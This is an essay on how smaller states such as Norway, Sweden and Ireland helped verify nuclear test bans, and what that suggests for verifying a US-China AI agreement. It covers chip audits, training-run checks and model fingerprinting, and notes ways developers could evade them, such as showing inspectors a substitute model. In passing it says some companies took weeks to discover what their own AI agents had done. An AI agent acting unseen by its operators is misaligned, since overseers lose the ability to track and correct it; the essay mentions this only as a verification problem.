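Smaller states have helped rival great powers reach agreements before, and the best-documented case is the ban on nuclear tests. The United States would accept a ban only if it could check that the Soviet Union was complying, and underground tests were hard to detect. Sweden and Norway, which had no nuclear weapons, did much of the work that made detection easier. The fullest account of Norway's part is *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna. All three worked at NORSAR, the Norwegian seismology institute, so they have some reason to rate its influence highly.

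### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because nobody could yet verify a ban on them reliably. Seismology was the most promising method, since an underground explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, but earthquakes do too, and the two had to be told apart.

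An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction and produces strong compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their path. An earthquake usually begins when two blocks of rock slide past each other, producing stronger shear waves, which shake the rock from side to side. To tell the two apart, analysts compare these waves and estimate the event's depth, since 30 kilometres down is far deeper than anyone can drill. These signs are often ambiguous for small events.

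Small explosions are also hard to distinguish from the constant background noise. A seismic array helps by combining recordings from many sensors. A signal reaches each sensor at a slightly different time, so a computer lines up the recordings and adds them together. The signal grows while the noise partly cancels out. If the noise at each sensor is independent, 25 sensors make the signal stand out five times as clearly as one does. The differences in arrival time also show which direction the signal came from.

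The delay between the arrivals of the two kinds of wave gives the distance to their source. In the region around a station, compressional waves travel at about 8 kilometres a second and the main shear waves at about 3.5, so a delay of 160 seconds means the source is about 1,000 kilometres away. One small array can therefore locate an event automatically, which used to take several stations.

Norway's rock carries seismic signals from the Soviet test sites well. In 1968 the United States agreed to pay for an array of 22 groups of sensors spread across 110 kilometres of southern Norway, and the two governments agreed that they could share the data openly. In 1976 the Americans cut the array to seven groups. NORSAR's scientists used some of the remaining sensors to test a design for a much smaller array, NORESS, which opened in 1985. Finland and Germany soon had similar arrays.

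Norwegian seismic recordings answered some doubts about a nuclear test ban. One concern was that a country could hide a test by setting it off just after a large earthquake. In a recording from 1979, the usual frequencies showed only an earthquake in the Soviet far east, but higher frequencies clearly showed a Soviet explosion of less than one kiloton a minute later.

NORSAR also helped with a dispute over whether the Soviet Union was breaking a 1974 agreement with the United States to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. Some Americans suspected that Soviet tests in the southern part of the site in Kazakhstan were well above the limit. In 1986 the American seismologist Otto Nuttli suggested that a type of shear wave would give a more reliable estimate of size. NORSAR's digital records then showed that southern explosions produced unusually strong compressional waves compared with their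 shear waves, so the usual method probably overestimated their size. Norway's data made a false accusation less likely, though American seismologists might have settled the matter later without NORSAR.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts, which Sweden had proposed and spent years preparing for. Console's *The GSE Story* lists Swedish working papers at a meeting of experts in 1973. A Swede chaired the group, and a Norwegian, Frode Ringdal, was its scientific secretary for all twenty years, although Norway was only an observer at the conference.

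The group's task was to design a monitoring system, and it left diplomats to decide whether to ban tests. Its first report, in 1978, proposed a network of more than fifty stations that would send data to international centres over the system that weather services already used. Each station would routinely report a few measurements of every signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and send the full recording only on request.

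The group first tested the design in 1984, in a trial that covered only the brief measurements. *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment*, by Romney, Huszar and colleagues, describes an exchange of this kind with reports from 37 countries. The Soviet Union had been reluctant to exchange more than these measurements, but in 1986, after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, its ambassador proposed exchanging full recordings as well. The group redesigned the system to include them and ran a second trial in 1991. A third was in full operation by January 1995.

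Norway worked hard to persuade diplomats. In June 1985 it chartered a plane from Geneva and showed its seismic arrays to 84 people from 41 countries. Chinese experts visited in 1986 and Soviet experts in 1987. American funding evidently did not make NORSAR unacceptable to the other side, perhaps because visitors could inspect the equipment and data themselves.

Treaty negotiations began in 1994. The negotiators adopted the group's data centre design and drew most of their list of 50 primary seismic stations from its third trial. The full system has 16 laboratories and 321 stations, six of them in Norway. The stations monitor ground vibrations, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

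The treaty leaves governments to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. The data centre in Vienna only lists events and distributes the data. A small country therefore doesn't have to trust American intelligence if it has people who can interpret the recordings. Ringdal and colleagues warn that interpreting them could be particularly difficult for developing countries.

### What the expertise changed

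The experts met for 17 years before negotiations became possible, and the political will for a ban came from the end of the Cold War rather than from their work. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, and the United States and Britain stopped in 1992. France and China kept testing until 1996, when the treaty was nearly finished.

The preparation probably made the treaty quicker to negotiate. Ringdal (1996) wrote that seismic monitoring was the most developed of the treaty's four methods, largely because of the group. For the other three, experts had to build a shared understanding during the talks. The experts left out several other methods, including satellites, partly because of cost and partly because too few countries had experience with them. But negotiators designed three networks in about two years without decades of joint trials, so they might have managed a seismic one too, though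 it would have been harder to get right because underground tests are the easiest to hide.

Speed mattered because the opportunity for a test ban was short. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. Two decades of expert work had weakened the objection about verification, but some senators still doubted that monitors could detect very small tests.

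India blocked agreement on the test ban treaty in Geneva, where the conference worked by consensus. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty can't enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that nine of these ratifications are missing, including those of the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty is still not in force, even though 179 countries have ratified it.

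Even so, testing has become very rare. In *Less testing was a choice. So is the future*, Floyd (2026), the head of the test-ban organisation, counts more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the treaty and fewer than a dozen since. The treaty doesn't explain the whole decline, because three of the main nuclear states had stopped testing before negotiations began. It may have made it easier for states to keep from testing, since its monitoring network lets each government see whether the others have resumed. Floyd says the network can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tons of TNT, about 3% of the Hiroshima bomb, and detected every test North Korea declared.

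A dispute in 2026 tested the limits of this expertise. In February, American officials accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) explains that the officials cited a signal of magnitude 2.75 near China's test site and claimed that China had muffled the blast, which a country can do by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. China denied the accusation.

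NORSAR found a small signal from the region in its own data. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that the signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as in an explosion. It also reports NORSAR's caution that natural earthquakes can look similar and that it could not locate the source precisely. The head of the test-ban organisation said its sensors had shown no sign of a nuclear test. The German institute SWP (2026) judged the seismic evidence inconclusive but still thought Germany should take the possibility of a test seriously.

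Norway could therefore tell other governments that the American claim was plausible but unproven, which is useful when one great power accuses another. Norway could not settle the question itself. On-site inspections might have, but the treaty allows them only after it enters into force.

### Ireland's resolutions

Ireland helped shape the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty even though it had no nuclear expertise to offer. In 1958 its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed at the UN that countries act to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He withdrew his first draft after many countries abstained on part of it, then returned with new versions each year. In December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted Ireland's resolution, which asked nuclear states not to hand over control of their weapons or the information needed to make them, and other states not to make or acquire nuclear weapons.

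The first two articles of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty contain very similar promises. Ireland probably influenced the wording and the choice of a narrow goal that both superpowers could accept. It had much less influence over the timing. Washington and Moscow disagreed for years over American plans to share nuclear forces with NATO allies, including West Germany, and could agree on a draft only after the United States dropped those plans. Both governments had strong reasons of their own to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Aiken's persistence gave them a text with wide support when they were ready to use it.

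His success is evidence against the idea that smaller states matter mainly through technical skill. However, the treaty placed most of its demands on countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agreement that reduced frontier risk would have to restrain the United States and China, which have less reason to welcome it than the nuclear powers had to welcome the treaty.

### Watching a warhead come apart

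Starting in 2007, Britain and Norway worked on how inspectors could confirm that a country had dismantled a nuclear warhead without learning how to build one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars Norway from seeking that knowledge and Britain from providing it.

Britain and Norway developed an "information barrier", a device that measures radiation from an object, compares the result with agreed criteria, and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. In June 2009 they tested it for a week in Norway and reversed their roles. Norwegians played a nuclear state that was dismantling a weapon, and British specialists played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. The inspectors used seals, tags and cameras to track the parts when they were out of sight.

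Both governments concluded that inspectors should eventually be able to follow a warhead through dismantlement with high confidence. But nothing in the exercise could prove that the object was a real warhead at the start, so inspectors could follow a fake through the whole process without knowing it.

The work attracted larger partners. The United States helped launch a wider partnership on disarmament verification in 2014, and joined Britain, Norway and Sweden in a smaller group the next year. No treaty has yet required a nuclear state to let outsiders watch it dismantle warheads, so the work's influence is still only potential. But it did show that a state without nuclear weapons can help design inspections of a state that has them, with neither having to reveal its secrets.

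### What an outsider could check in an AI agreement

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a joint statement in which prominent scientists, several of them from China, credit scientific and governmental coordination during the Cold War with helping to avert nuclear catastrophe.

Suppose that the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs and to test their largest models before using them. A neutral country might help check several things:

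| What to check | How an outsider could check it | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Compare declared sites with satellite images and power use, then visit them | What the computers are calculating |
| Chips | Keep a register of serial numbers and audit random samples | Chips that never entered the register |
| Training runs | Collect usage reports and test whether chips are busy | A run spread across many sites or disguised as other work |
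| Evaluation results | Repeat the test on the same model | A more capable model that the developer kept back |

The methods for chips and training runs come from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. One is to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't reply in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the calculation, much as the information barrier shows only a pass or a fail.

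Random audits of the register could require checking fairly few chips. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, an auditor who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. The sample doesn't need to grow with the size of the register. But in a register of three million chips, 1% is 30,000, enough for a large cluster. To catch a diversion of 0.1%, or 3,000 chips, with the same confidence, the auditor would need to check about 3,000. The auditor would also need to choose the sample without the owner knowing it in advance, since the owner could otherwise borrow chips to fill the gaps.

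AI evaluations would face the same problem as warhead inspections, where a state could present a fake. A developer could give inspectors a model that passes every test while using a different one internally. To guard against this, the developer could record a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights, which inspectors could later compare with the models running on randomly chosen machines. Inspectors would need regular access to the data centre. They would also have to decide how much a model can change before it needs a new test, since it changes whenever its developer trains it further.

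### Where the comparison breaks down

Norway's influence came partly from its ability to record Soviet nuclear explosions from its own territory, which gave it evidence the Soviet Union could not withhold. An AI training run sends out no comparable signal. A satellite can show a large data centre and its cooling equipment, but the building looks much the same whether it is training a dangerous model or serving customers. UK AISI, by contrast with Norway, depends on developers for access.

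Governments carried out nuclear tests themselves, so they knew what they had done. But private companies build frontier AI models, and in 2026 some took weeks to discover what their own agents had done. A government could therefore break an AI agreement without knowing it. Verification would have to cover companies as well as states, and companies might resist for fear that inspectors would expose trade secrets to competitors.

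AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Every bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can measure, but anyone with a trained model's weights can copy it in hours. Inspecting training runs could stop developers from building a dangerous model, but it would do little about a copy that someone had already stolen or published.

The pace of change may be the hardest difference to manage. The Group of Scientific Experts took two years to write its first report and another eleven to complete a major redesign. That was acceptable because the physics of an underground explosion didn't change. But the token limit in the Network's 2025 hacking tests was badly out of date within a year.

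An AI agreement might not need such high standards of proof. The test ban covers every nuclear explosion, however small, so even a magnitude 2.75 event can cause a dispute. An AI agreement limited to the largest training runs would cover projects with tens of thousands of chips or more, and these projects are much harder to hide than a small explosion. The agreement would become weaker if developers learned to get the same capabilities from less computing power.

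### An atomic agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear facilities to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. In September 2026, Norway's prime minister pointed to it as a model when he called for a UN institution on AI. Wasil and Durgin note that China's government has said it supports UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI.

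*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an International AI Agency that would write safety standards, monitor whether developers follow them, and help countries share the benefits of frontier models. The agency would grow gradually out of the AI safety institutes and summits. It would start with simple checks, such as whether companies have published the documents they promised, and later inspect data centres. A separate agreement would enforce the standards by allowing only countries that met them to import the most advanced chips.

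One objection is that governments agreed about the dangers of nuclear technology in 1957 but don't agree about those of AI. The proposal relies on independent evaluations to supply the missing evidence. That was a reasonable hope in 2024, and the 2026 tests did persuade many people that AI systems can carry out serious cyberattacks. But there is much less agreement about how to respond. The Trump administration accepts that frontier models pose security risks and still opposes international regulation.

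Critics also argue that AI, unlike nuclear material, is intangible software. According to the proposal, this is true of a finished model, but training one takes enormous, visible and expensive equipment. Some steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with at least six manufacturers for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control. This is a good answer for training, but it doesn't cover how developers use a model afterwards. An inspector who checked only the size of training runs would have had no warning of the Hugging Face breach.

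A third criticism is that the IAEA has failed. The agency's defenders point to its widely respected inspections and its 178 member countries. North Korea's weapons show the limits of inspection, because inspectors can report a violation but only governments can respond to it. AI inspectors would face the same limits.

The proposal is weaker on who would be inspected. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear states, including the United States and China, accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agency with the same rules could inspect a data centre in Norway or Brazil but not the laboratories where most of the danger arises. The chip agreement has a similar weakness, since a threat to cut off imports would put little pressure on the United States,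 whose companies design the best chips. The agreement might appeal more to China, which could accept inspections in return for chips that American rules now deny it, but the United States would have to be willing to sell them.

A rival proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues would certify jurisdictions, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does, instead of inspecting individual companies. Each government would regulate its own developers, and outsiders would check whether it did so properly. The United States and China may find this easier to accept because no foreign inspector would have to enter a laboratory. But the United States would first need binding federal rules for outsiders to check.

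A counterpart to the Group of Scientific Experts would require much less from either government. The Network doesn't fill this role because China is not a member, whereas the seismologists' group included both superpowers from the start. Singapore has already hosted researchers from both countries and could invite them, and specialists from Britain and elsewhere, to run the same tests on an open-weight model and work out why their scores differ. Nobody would have to reveal an unreleased model or agree to any limit on development. Having tried the same methods, the two countries would also have something practical to discuss in their new dialogue. The group would have to publish its first results within months, because a report that took two years would describe models no longer in use.
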